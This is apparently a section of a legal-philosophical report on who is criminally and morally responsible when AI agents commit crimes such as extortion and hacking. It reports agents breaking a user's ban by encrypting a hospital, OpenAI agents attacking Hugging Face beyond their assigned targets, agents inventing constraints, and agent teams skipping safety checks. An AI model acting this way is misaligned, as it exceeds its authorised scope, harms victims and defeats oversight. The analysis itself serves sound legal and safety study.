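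If an extortionist hires a human hacker, prosecutors can often charge both with conspiracy before either has attacked anything. US federal courts can also hold the extortionist responsible for the hacker's other crimes if those crimes were foreseeable and served their plan. An extortionist who uses an AI agent instead avoids both risks, unless another person is involved.

He is still guilty of the extortion. Innocent agency is the rule that someone who commits a crime through a person who is not guilty counts as having committed it directly. Krook illustrates it with *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century English case. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The wife didn't know about the poison, so Saunders was guilty of murder and she was not.

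Coco doubts that this rule fits an AI, because an AI is not a person. He would say that the user commits the crime directly, using the AI as a tool, as if he had fired a gun. He acknowledges that this makes little practical difference, because the user is the perpetrator either way. Some statutes avoid the question. US federal law punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if he did it himself. For its offenses of damaging computers, the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 treats causing an act the same as doing it.

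Unlike a gun, an agent can choose its target. The closest precedent for a tool that keeps going without its user is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, but he misjudged how fast it would do so, and it crashed machines at universities and military sites. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access, but not that he intended the damage.

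Morris was guilty even though he had not chosen the individual computers and gave the program no further directions. But he had written the rules it followed. An agent that picks its own methods is less under its user's control, and the court had no reason to consider such a case.

### Does the user have to know the details?

In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a member of a paramilitary group guided attackers to a pub. He knew they were planning an attack, but not whether they would use a bomb, guns or something else. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for his part in the bombing because a bombing was one of the crimes he knew they might commit.

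Maxwell was an accomplice, so the case applies to an AI agent's user only by analogy. But it would be strange to require more knowledge from the person who started a crime than from someone who helped with it.

The statutes support the same conclusion. Under the Computer Misuse Act, a person who intends to gain unauthorized access need not have any particular computer or data in mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers anyone who threatens computers or data with intent to extort money from "any person". A user who types "extort money from businesses" therefore has the necessary intent, even though the agent makes five of the six decisions in the operation. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, also concludes that the analysis of the user's guilt is essentially the same when AI is involved.

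Proving what the user typed may be harder. Krook notes that prosecutors could use chat logs as evidence, and that a US court in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times has ordered an AI company to preserve them. If the user ran a downloaded model and deleted the record, investigators may be unable to show that he asked for a crime.

A user can also say that he thought the work was authorized, which is a defense to a hacking charge if it is true. The extortionist of summer 2025 told his agent that the work was authorized, but he could hardly have used that defense in court because he had sent ransom notes.

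### When the agent goes further than the user wanted

In a variation on the earlier example, a user tells his agent to extort businesses but leave hospitals alone. This time the agent also encrypts a hospital's systems. An ambulance has to go to another hospital, and the patient dies.

Krook argues that users are responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possible outcome. He takes this rule from *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), but the UK Supreme Court abandoned it in *R v Jogee* (2016). Jogee had encouraged a friend, who then stabbed a man to death. The court held that foreseeing a crime is only evidence of an intention to help with it. To be guilty of murder, an accomplice must have intended to help or encourage someone to kill or seriously injure another person.

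*Jogee* does not strictly apply to the hospital case, because it concerns accomplices and there was no guilty principal for the user to help. The user would be the perpetrator, so prosecutors would have to prove that he had the mental state each crime requires.

| Crime | English law | US law | Is the user guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | An unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain or to cause loss | A threat or demand over computers or data, with intent to extort | Probably, but the ban on hospitals gives him an argument |
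| Computer attack that kills | A knowingly unauthorized act, and at least recklessness about serious harm | Intentional damage to a computer, and at least recklessness about death | Perhaps, if he knew the agent might ignore the ban |
| Murder | Intent to kill or cause serious injury | Varies by state; extreme disregard for life can be enough | Probably not |
| Manslaughter | A crime that any reasonable person would see as risking some physical harm, or gross negligence | Usually recklessness or criminal negligence | Possibly |

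If the user had said nothing about hospitals, he would almost certainly be guilty of extorting this one, because he can be guilty without having chosen the victim himself. His ban on targeting hospitals makes the case harder. Saunders meant to poison his wife but killed his child instead. Although he didn't want the child to die, he was guilty of murder because he meant to kill someone. Archer had advised him and supplied the poison, but the judges held that Archer was not an accessory to the child's murder, because he had agreed only to the killing of the wife.

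If the agent is just a tool, the user is in Saunders' position, and the hospital is another victim of the crime he intended. But an agent can disobey, unlike poison, and a court that gave weight to the agent's choice might treat the user more like Archer. The user would still be guilty of extorting any other firms, and probably of money laundering if he knowingly kept the hospital's money.

For the computer offenses, the ban could count against him. It suggests that he knew attacks on hospitals were dangerous, so his guilt may depend on whether he knew that the agent tended to ignore instructions. He was probably reckless if he had seen it break other limits, but probably not if it had always obeyed him. Both countries allow a life sentence for the most serious version of these offenses, so they could matter more to him than the extortion charge.

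English law is stricter about manslaughter. The user can be guilty without foreseeing any harm if he intentionally committed a crime that any reasonable person would recognize as physically dangerous. Encrypting a hospital's systems probably meets that test, while encrypting an accounting firm's probably doesn't. The result could depend on whether the court looks at what the agent did or at what the user told it to do. *Jogee* applies the same test of danger to accomplices, with an exception for an overwhelming event that nobody in their position could have expected. A lawyer for the user would presumably argue that the agent's disobedience was such an event.

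Many U.S. states treat some deaths during a felony as murder even if nobody meant to kill, but they often limit this to listed or inherently dangerous felonies. The federal rule lists burglary and robbery but not extortion or hacking. Prosecutors might instead rely on a case like *People v. Knoller*, which Just Security describes. Marjorie Knoller's two dogs killed a neighbor after about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or threatening. The California Supreme Court held that murder without intent to kill requires awareness of endangering another person's life. A user who had watched his agent shut down one hospital after another might have had that awareness, but one whose agent broke the ban once, without warning, would not.

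Prosecutors would also have to prove that the attack caused the death. In 2020, criminals encrypted systems at Düsseldorf University Hospital, apparently by mistake, since their ransom note was addressed to the affiliated university. A patient died after her ambulance went to another city. German prosecutors investigated a possible negligent homicide but concluded that they could not show the delay had killed her.

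### People the agent hires

Under *Johnson v. Youden* (1950), someone an agent hires can be guilty as an accomplice only if he knows the essential facts that make the act a crime. A person the agent pays to collect a parcel containing an extortion payment is guilty if he knows what it is, but not if he thinks it contains books. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, so a worker who suspects a crime and chooses not to ask risks conviction.

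When the user is a criminal, the ordinary rules apply to a worker who knows about the crime, because he is helping a guilty person. The question is harder when the agent turned to crime while pursuing a lawful goal. Krook argues that an accomplice can be guilty even if nobody can prosecute the one who gave him the task. That is true if there is a human principal who, for example, is dead, is missing or has a personal defense. But if Coco is right that an accomplice needs a crime to help with, someone who knowingly rents a server to an extorting AI agent might escape liability, because no person committed the extortion. A worker who carries out the criminal act himself would still be guilty as a perpetrator.

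Krook expects courts to develop a duty for such workers to take reasonable care, for example by checking before they accept a huge payment. This would probably make careless workers liable, but a duty to investigate every routine errand would be unrealistic.

### When the user's goal was lawful

Krook imagines a user who asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. He concludes that nobody is guilty, except any hired workers who knew. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the law can't punish the agent.

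This is convincing if the user had no reason to expect a crime. But if he was virtually certain that the agent would break into someone's systems, a court could find that he intended the break-in, even if his own goal was lawful. US courts also treat willful blindness as knowledge, which covers someone who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it.

"Make money, I don't care how" is not enough for either by itself. A user who knows that the agent hacks in one run out of twenty is arguably reckless, but he isn't close to certain that it will. The main hacking offenses in both countries require him to intend the unauthorized access. If someone died as a result of the hacking, however, recklessness could be enough for manslaughter, so he could be guilty of causing the death but not of the break-in that led to it.

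Coco suggests that a user could also be guilty for failing to act if he later realizes what a system is doing, has a duty to stop it and deliberately lets it continue. This should be fairly easy to show for an extortion agent, since the user would be leaving it running knowing that it was extorting people for him.

### The argument over charging OpenAI

About two weeks after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging the company under the CFAA. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) also asked how the case differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that had escaped.

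The main difference is that Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* objects to a CFAA charge because the law requires intent and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) agrees that a person who knowingly did the same thing would have committed a crime, but considers the question more complex when an agent does it.

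Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could get around this by relying on recklessness. The CFAA punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. They argue that a company might be reckless if it switches off a powerful model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software weaknesses and leaves it some connection to the internet.

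There is decent evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a paper on the ExploitGym test reported in May that agents looked beyond their assigned targets. OpenAI's staff also saw agents using an improvised message board in late June and decided to let the run continue.

But in the provision that Cohen and colleagues quote, recklessness applies only to the damage. The access still has to be intentional, and carelessness about the safeguards doesn't make it intentional. Their precedents have the same weakness. Besides *Morris*, they cite a 2021 case in which a court let a car owner sue Porsche over a software update that the company had sent to the car intentionally but that had caused unintended damage.

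A better argument might be that the agents' own behavior counts as the company's. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court held that a company can be guilty of crimes its employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. US courts have applied this even when employees broke company rules, so the instruction to use only the specified weakness might not protect OpenAI. Just Security expects that companies will be increasingly likely to face criminal liability for what their AI agents do.

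Under *New York Central*, an employee's guilt transfers to the company, but an AI agent has no guilt to transfer. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that the agent's written reasoning, such as "arguably unauthorized", can substitute for a guilty mind. Stealing from Hugging Face also probably did not benefit OpenAI, which wanted an accurate test.

English law seems to leave a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic hacking offense in the Computer Misuse Act requires intent to gain unauthorized access. The law firm asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause serious harm online should be a separate crime.

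President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* of June 2, 2026 doesn't change this. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that the order directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, and specifically mentions people who employ AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. The order creates no new offenses and relies on existing laws, including those on computer crime and wire fraud, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

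An extortionist who delegates his campaign to an agent is an obvious target of this order. Cohen and colleagues also warn that companies testing agents with weaker safeguards may face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. But an order about enforcement can only make prosecutors more willing to bring a case, and they would still have to prove intentional access.

### The developer of a model that a criminal uses

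When a customer uses a developer's model for extortion, the customer is guilty of a crime, so the developer, unlike OpenAI, could be an accomplice. Under US law, though, an accomplice must want the crime to succeed, and knowing that some customers are criminals isn't enough.

Just Security compares two cases. Employees of the advertising site Backpage edited prostitution ads to hide what the ads were selling and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderation. Two executives pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

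A company that sells a general-purpose model looks much more like FedEx. Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said in August 2025 that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse if they had no criminal intent. He was speaking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but added that the law is "technology neutral". Someone who strips the safeguards from a model and markets it to extortionists would be closer to Backpage.

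Criminal charges against a developer for its own recklessness are possible but rarely succeed. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a burning Pinto, arguing that Ford knew the car's fuel tank was dangerous, but a jury acquitted the company. After the fatal crash of Uber's self-driving car in 2018, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but not the company.

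### Proposals for crimes with no guilty person

Coco distinguishes crimes that people commit with AI from crimes committed by AI. Delegated extortion belongs in the first group, no matter how many decisions the agent made. The second group contains what Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch in 2019 called "hard AI crime", where nobody can trace responsibility back to a person's wrongful act. The attack on Hugging Face may be an example. Many of these cases are hard because of how legislatures wrote the offense. If a hacking law covered recklessness about access, the Hugging Face attack might be an ordinary corporate crime.

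Krook proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent or carelessness, for users who run agents with well-known dangers. He compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal under the UK's Animals Act 1971. That law makes keepers pay compensation, which is much less serious than a conviction. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 may be a closer model, because it makes an owner guilty if a dog is dangerously out of control, even if the owner did nothing wrong on the day.

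Krook sees a weakness in his own proposal. If an agent has never misbehaved before, its user has no known danger to guard against, so there might be nobody to prosecute for harming the first victims. The rule could also cover many ordinary people, because once everyone knows that agents sometimes break into systems, anyone who uses one might be running a known risk. He would limit strict liability for developers to serious harm to the public, by analogy with chemical pollution.

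He also considers making it a crime to jailbreak a model. This would catch criminals before they harmed anyone, but as Krook notes, it would burden people who test models' safeguards for legitimate reasons.

Gervais and Nay would punish reckless deployment directly. Lawmakers could make it an offense to release an inadequately controlled agent into a setting where it creates an unjustifiable risk, even if it does no harm. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that a broad version could discourage useful work, and they want criminal law to remain a backstop to regulation and lawsuits. This seems the best fit of the proposals here for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because it punishes a decision that people made. Prosecutors would still have to prove that those people knew of the risk.

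Their broader claim is that intent has always been partly a legal construction. Courts infer it from behavior, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional:

- how much initiative the system shows
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
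- how hard its behavior is to explain
- how risky the setting is

Gervais and Nay tested the second factor by giving agents tasks in which one approach after another failed. In 50 trials, the agents never drifted from their goal. In a separate set of 100 negotiations, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions. Claude Code designed and ran most of this work with little human steering, so the experiments would be worth repeating under closer supervision.

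These findings could help prosecutors show that a company knew its agents might deceive people or refuse to give up, but they don't establish that anyone wanted a crime committed. Gervais and Nay accept this, and say conduct might count as intentional in a lawsuit but not in a criminal trial.

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to use an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would treat how strongly the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. A graph of who influenced what would then help them divide responsibility among the developer, the company that deployed the system, and the user.

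Treating an agent's persistence as evidence of the user's intent might work well when the user is a criminal, because an agent that pursues extortion for days probably got the idea from someone. But it could mislead a court when the user's goal was lawful. If an agent told to make money turns to extortion, its persistence is evidence of its own tendencies and only weak evidence of what the user wanted.

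### Punishing the AI itself

Some lawyers, including Gabriel Hallevy, would hold the AI itself criminally liable. Abbott and Sarch examined the idea but rejected it in favor of more modest changes to the law. In 2024, Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor proposed a system of penalties outside criminal law to deter AI agents from causing harm. Deterrence has some appeal because it doesn't depend on whether an AI can deserve blame. If an agent weighs the consequences of its actions, a penalty might change what it does.

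Coco, like Gervais and Nay, rejects criminal liability for AI, mainly because punishment requires someone who can be blamed and feel the consequences. Krook adds that, in practice, it isn't clear what a court would punish. If it shut down one instance, the user could start another within seconds. Banning the whole model would also punish everyone who uses it lawfully. He discusses a proposal to group each user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that could own money and pay fines. That might work for a legitimate business, but an extortionist would have his agents send him the money before anyone could fine them.

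## Does delegation to an agent leave no one responsible?

Someone who delegates a crime to an AI agent is still morally responsible for it, because he chose the goal and could have chosen not to pursue it. But for about two decades, philosophers have argued that a machine acting on its own can create a "responsibility gap", in which harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for being blamed. The argument is most convincing when the user wanted something lawful, but parts of it still hold when he wanted a crime.

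Moral responsibility is separate from legal guilt. People can deserve blame for things that no statute covers, and strict liability laws allow courts to convict people who did nothing wrong.

### The argument for a gap

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

- People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
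- When a machine learns as it operates, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does.
- It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the elevator properly, but the elevator has since changed its own settings. Matthias thought society couldn't do without such machines and would have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

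The language models behind today's agents usually don't change during a task, because training ends before release. But an agent's record of its own actions grows with every step, and nobody can foresee everything the agent will do in response to that record. Matthias also mentioned machines that act out of their makers' sight or too fast for anyone to supervise, which describes many AI agents.

Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. This would be a war crime if a human pilot did it, so Sparrow asked whom we should blame when an AI does it.

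Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame an autonomous weapon's programmers if they had warned the army about its limits, or if it had become independent enough to make choices they couldn't predict. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because he accepted a risk by sending the weapon into battle, as he would by firing artillery that might miss. Sparrow accepted this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but argued that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. The machine can't take the blame either, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

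Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. He concluded that using the weapons would be unethical, because someone must be able to answer for every death in a war.

### Four gaps and the wish to punish

Both arguments are mainly about blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that responsibility also includes being able to explain a decision and preventing harm. It distinguishes four gaps, which could all occur when people delegate work to agents.

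| Gap | What is missing | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An agent with a lawful goal extorts a firm, and nobody could have expected it |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision | An extortionist can't say why his agent picked one firm over another |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain and justify its conduct | A government office can't explain what an agent did on its behalf |
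| Active responsibility | People who know they should prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | An engineer sees a warning sign and assumes it is another team's job |

People may also want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. Danaher described this "retribution gap" in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). He cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even when doing so left them worse off, and tended to match the punishment to the offender's guilt. As robots cause more harm, he argues, people will look for someone to punish, but often neither the robot nor its makers will deserve it. The makers may deserve a little blame, but once it is spread across a large team, each person's share may be tiny compared with the harm.

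Danaher acknowledges that someone who believes in punishing only the guilty might see no gap, since no guilty person goes free. But he worries that people will look for a scapegoat, and he warns that a company could benefit from making its robots seem human enough to attract the blame. Aaron Walton raised a similar worry about the JadePuffer attack, complaining that people were using the criminal's name for the agent.

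### The many hands in a delegated crime

Responsibility can also be unclear among people. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who should answer for it. Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea in 1996 to computing, where large teams build software partly from components that other people wrote. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and companies can produce culpability gaps even without machines that learn.

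A delegated extortion campaign can involve at least five kinds of participants:

- the user
- whoever built the harness that runs the model
- the model's developer
- the companies whose tools, servers and payment services the agent uses
- people the agent hires

An outsider may also get an agent to do something its owner never wanted. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents in a live laboratory, leaves open who should be held responsible in that case: the owner, the person who triggered the behavior, or the organization that deployed the agent. Responsibility is even harder to assign when agents trigger one another.

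Krook connects the problem to 2025 work by Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein on organizations that use language models. They describe a problem of many agents, many levels and many interactions, and all three are present in a delegated crime. The work may pass from an orchestrator to subagents and hired people. Within the developer, an engineer, a team and the whole company may each bear some responsibility. A vague instruction, a harness that allows too much and a password the agent happens to find may interact to cause a harm that none of them would have caused alone.

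Still, having many participants doesn't make every one of them hard to blame. The extortionist meant to commit the crime, no matter how many companies' services he used. The problem of many hands mainly affects the others, who may each have made a small mistake or none.

### Replies to the argument

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists several, including Daniel Tigard, who thinks the gap disappears once we are clear about what responsibility means. In his view, our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. This is plausible for demanding explanations and correcting behavior, which we can do with a machine to some extent, but less convincing for blame, because adjusting a machine doesn't give victims what they want from a wrongdoer.

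Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI will sometimes cause harm without anyone being to blame, but don't see this as a new problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and we tolerate this if the risk is as low as technology allows and no one bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for AI. Simpson and Müller's argument also can only help people who use agents for acceptable purposes, which excludes someone who uses one to run an extortion campaign.

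Christian List suggests that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as companies and other organized groups arguably do. A company can weigh reasons, make decisions and act on them, even though it has no mind of its own. List argues that an AI system might be responsible too if it could make moral judgments and act on them. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they could function as moral agents or if someone had arranged to take on the liability.

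Danaher gives a reason to doubt that this would satisfy victims. After the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers punished, not just banks fined. Companies at least have money to lose and employees who can change how they work, and today's agents have neither. Even if an agent could be responsible, that wouldn't excuse a criminal user, just as hiring a human hacker, who is clearly responsible for what he does, doesn't excuse an extortionist.

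*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that responsibility gaps come from how people structure delegation rather than from complexity itself. That seems like the right place to look, because a person decided how much to delegate and which limits to set. But that person isn't necessarily to blame for everything that happens afterward.

### When the user wanted a crime

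In Matthias's examples, which also include a Mars rover, a system that diagnoses cancer and a robot pet, nobody running the machine wants to hurt anyone, but an extortionist who uses an agent does. He can't predict each step his agent will take, but he knows that it will extort someone, and he could have prevented all of it by not starting. He therefore meets Matthias's conditions for responsibility, and there is no gap for the extortion itself.

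Responsibility for the choice of victim is less clear. Sparrow would say that if the agent really chooses its own targets, the person who sent it can't be responsible for the choice. But the officer in his example had enemies he was allowed to attack, and it may be unfair to blame him because the weapon attacked other people instead. An extortionist has no permissible targets, so whichever firm the agent picks, it does the kind of wrong he asked for.

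*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that select targets. It compares the user to someone who delegates authority to another person and remains responsible for the foreseeable results. It suggests that the user can never pass all of this responsibility to the model's provider or the toolmaker. Someone who types "extort money from businesses" can easily foresee break-ins, stolen files and ransom notes, even if they never learn the victims' names.

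Leaving the choice of victims to an agent may even make the user's conduct worse. Sparrow argues that land mines are wrong partly because no one takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed, which shows contempt for the victims. An extortionist who doesn't care whether his agent ruins a bank or a small charity shows some of the same contempt. If he had picked the bank himself, he would at least have had to consider whom he was harming.

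### What stays open

Some harms go beyond what the user planned. The user who told his agent to leave hospitals alone is to blame for running an extortion campaign, and for any risk to hospitals that he knew about. But if the agent had always obeyed him before, it is hard to blame him for a patient's death as if he had intended it. The patient's family may feel that his punishment doesn't match their loss. This can happen without AI, for example when a burglar frightens someone who then has a heart attack. But an agent makes many decisions that its user never sees, so unplanned harms may be more common with agents.

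It is also unclear how much blame each party deserves. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a careless developer to the story made participants rate the human user as less responsible but hardly changed how they rated the AI. People therefore seem to divide blame among the humans involved as if there were a fixed amount of it. They shouldn't divide it this way, since two people who rob a bank together can each be fully to blame.

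Mukherjee and Chang avoid this mistake in their proposed graph of who influenced what. If a defective system leads a naive user into harm, they put nearly all the weight on the developer. If a sophisticated user deliberately exploits the defect, they weight both heavily, so the developer's carelessness doesn't excuse the user. They accept that the user's malicious act could legally displace the developer as the cause of the harm, though the developer might still be partly liable.

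An unidentified user creates a different problem. He is just as responsible as one the police have arrested, but the evidence is missing. To the victim, this may feel much like a retribution gap. For about a week, Hugging Face didn't know whether there was a criminal to look for. When the user can't be found, people may blame whoever they can find, such as the developer or the company that hosted the server. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* counts holding the wrong party liable as a kind of gap.

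Finally, a victim may want to know why the agent picked them. Sparrow thinks the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why. An extortionist who delegated the choice of victim can say only who was responsible, even if he confesses fully. The agent's record may contain its written reasoning, but he may have deleted it. If so, there is no culpability gap for the extortion, but a gap in moral accountability remains.

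### When the user wanted something lawful

The user who asked for $100,000 by the end of the month is much more like the people in Matthias's examples. He didn't want anyone extorted, and if he had no reason to expect it, he doesn't deserve blame for it.

But Matthias sets too high a standard for foresight. He acknowledges in a footnote that people can predict a machine's errors statistically, but dismisses this because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. We often blame people for taking statistical risks. A driver who sets off after 30 hours without sleep is to blame if he hits a car, even though he couldn't have predicted which one. A user who knows that his agent sometimes breaks into other people's systems is in a similar position.

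What people can reasonably foresee also changes. After the incidents of 2026, someone who gives an agent a server, a bank account and a demanding target has more reason to expect trouble than a year earlier. But a person who asks an agent for school statistics still has little reason to expect it to try to break into a government website.

The developer usually knows more than the user from its own tests, and it may have limited what the user could see. Mukherjee and Chang argue that if a developer's design prevents the user from observing subagents, the user's failure to stop them doesn't relieve the developer of responsibility.

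Even so, the knowledge may be scattered across the company. At OpenAI, different people saw different warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, so perhaps no individual knew enough to deserve much blame. The company as a whole had plenty of warning, though, so List's comparison with groups may be more useful for thinking about the developer than the agent.

A responsibility gap can still arise if the user had no reason to expect a crime and the developer took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller would accept this gap for the sake of a useful technology. The evidence about testing and monitoring in 2026 suggests that developers were not yet taking every reasonable precaution.

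### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

People in a group are often less likely to help in an emergency than someone alone, partly because each expects another person to act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. AI agents seem to behave similarly.

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but acted less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) tested why. The researchers gave the same software tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They tested five Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

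In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The other task was to recommend news articles that would attract many readers but contain little misinformation, and these goals also conflicted. The researchers measured how far each program favored safety.

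On the sepsis task, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's when both used Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at 3 points, so more capable models didn't consistently do worse in teams.

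Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the team worked. The table gives the average improvement in safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

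The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change anyone's work. On the sepsis task, having a safety lead closed the gap on average, although it made no difference for the oldest model. On the news task, the lead alone had no clear effect. Adding a document of safety requirements gave the most reliable results. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

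To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, and less likely to fix it if they noticed that it was missing patients. Some explained the problem away or left it to someone else. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, where the result could have been due to chance. The researchers didn't control these behaviors, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

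None of this involved a criminal, but in a further experiment some clients wanted help with things like evading sanctions or predatory lending. Teams of agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, including these. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals were less ethical than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead made them more ethical than the single agent's. An extortionist has no reason to add one, so whoever builds the software that runs the team would have to do it.

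Whether these agents deserve blame is a separate question. Srinivasan and colleagues measure whether agents in a team fail to prevent harm that they would prevent alone. They distinguish this behavior from theories about blame for an outcome that several agents could each have prevented. An agent can ignore a dangerous fault without meeting the conditions for blame. Many of the agents were also following instructions to work on one part of the program.

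In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that criminologists should study AI agents as participants in society, not only as tools. That could help explain crimes that arise when agents interact. But even when we can explain why a team of agents caused harm, the people who set up the team can still bear all the blame.

The findings do matter for judging those people. Someone who ran a team of agents before anyone had studied the problem could say he had no reason to expect them to ignore faults outside their own tasks. A company that now runs such a team on dangerous work, without putting anyone in charge of safety, will find it harder to say that.

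## What does the debate on autonomous weapons teach about control?

Sparrow asked whom to blame after an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Campaigners and diplomats have mostly asked how much control people must keep over such a weapon so that someone can answer for what it does. Their standard, meaningful human control, is useful for AI agents with lawful goals but much less useful for delegated crime, because it assumes that the person in control wants to obey the law.

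### Where the standard came from

Article 36 is a British campaign group named after a treaty provision that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In its April 2013 paper, *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, the group called for an international legal duty to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control.

In June 2013, a minister repeated in the House of Commons the British government's promise that its weapons would always be under human control (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Thomas Nash, the director of Article 36, considered the promise important but wanted the government to explain what it meant (IBTimes UK, *Rage Against The Machines*). Without an explanation, a government could claim human control over a weapon whose operator did almost nothing. Article 36 (2015) later wrote that control must be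 more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted to stop machines from deciding who lives and who dies. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to diplomats by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), describes that decision as a power that only humans had held before.

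### What control involves

People can have meaningful control over a weapon without approving every shot. In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that such control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and a user who has accurate information about the weapon, the setting and the intended result. They also wanted the user to be able to intervene in time and someone to be accountable for the outcome. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limits on the types of targets, and on how long, where and on what scale a weapon may operate.

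Suppose a warship's crew sets a defensive gun to fire automatically at incoming missiles for one hour, in an empty stretch of sea, while an officer who knows the gun's weaknesses watches and can switch it off. Nobody picks the individual targets, but the officer has a good idea of what the gun will do. The user who asked his agent for $100,000 by the end of the month could have had similar control by restricting the agent to accounts and servers he listed, setting a date for it to stop, and reading its log as it worked.

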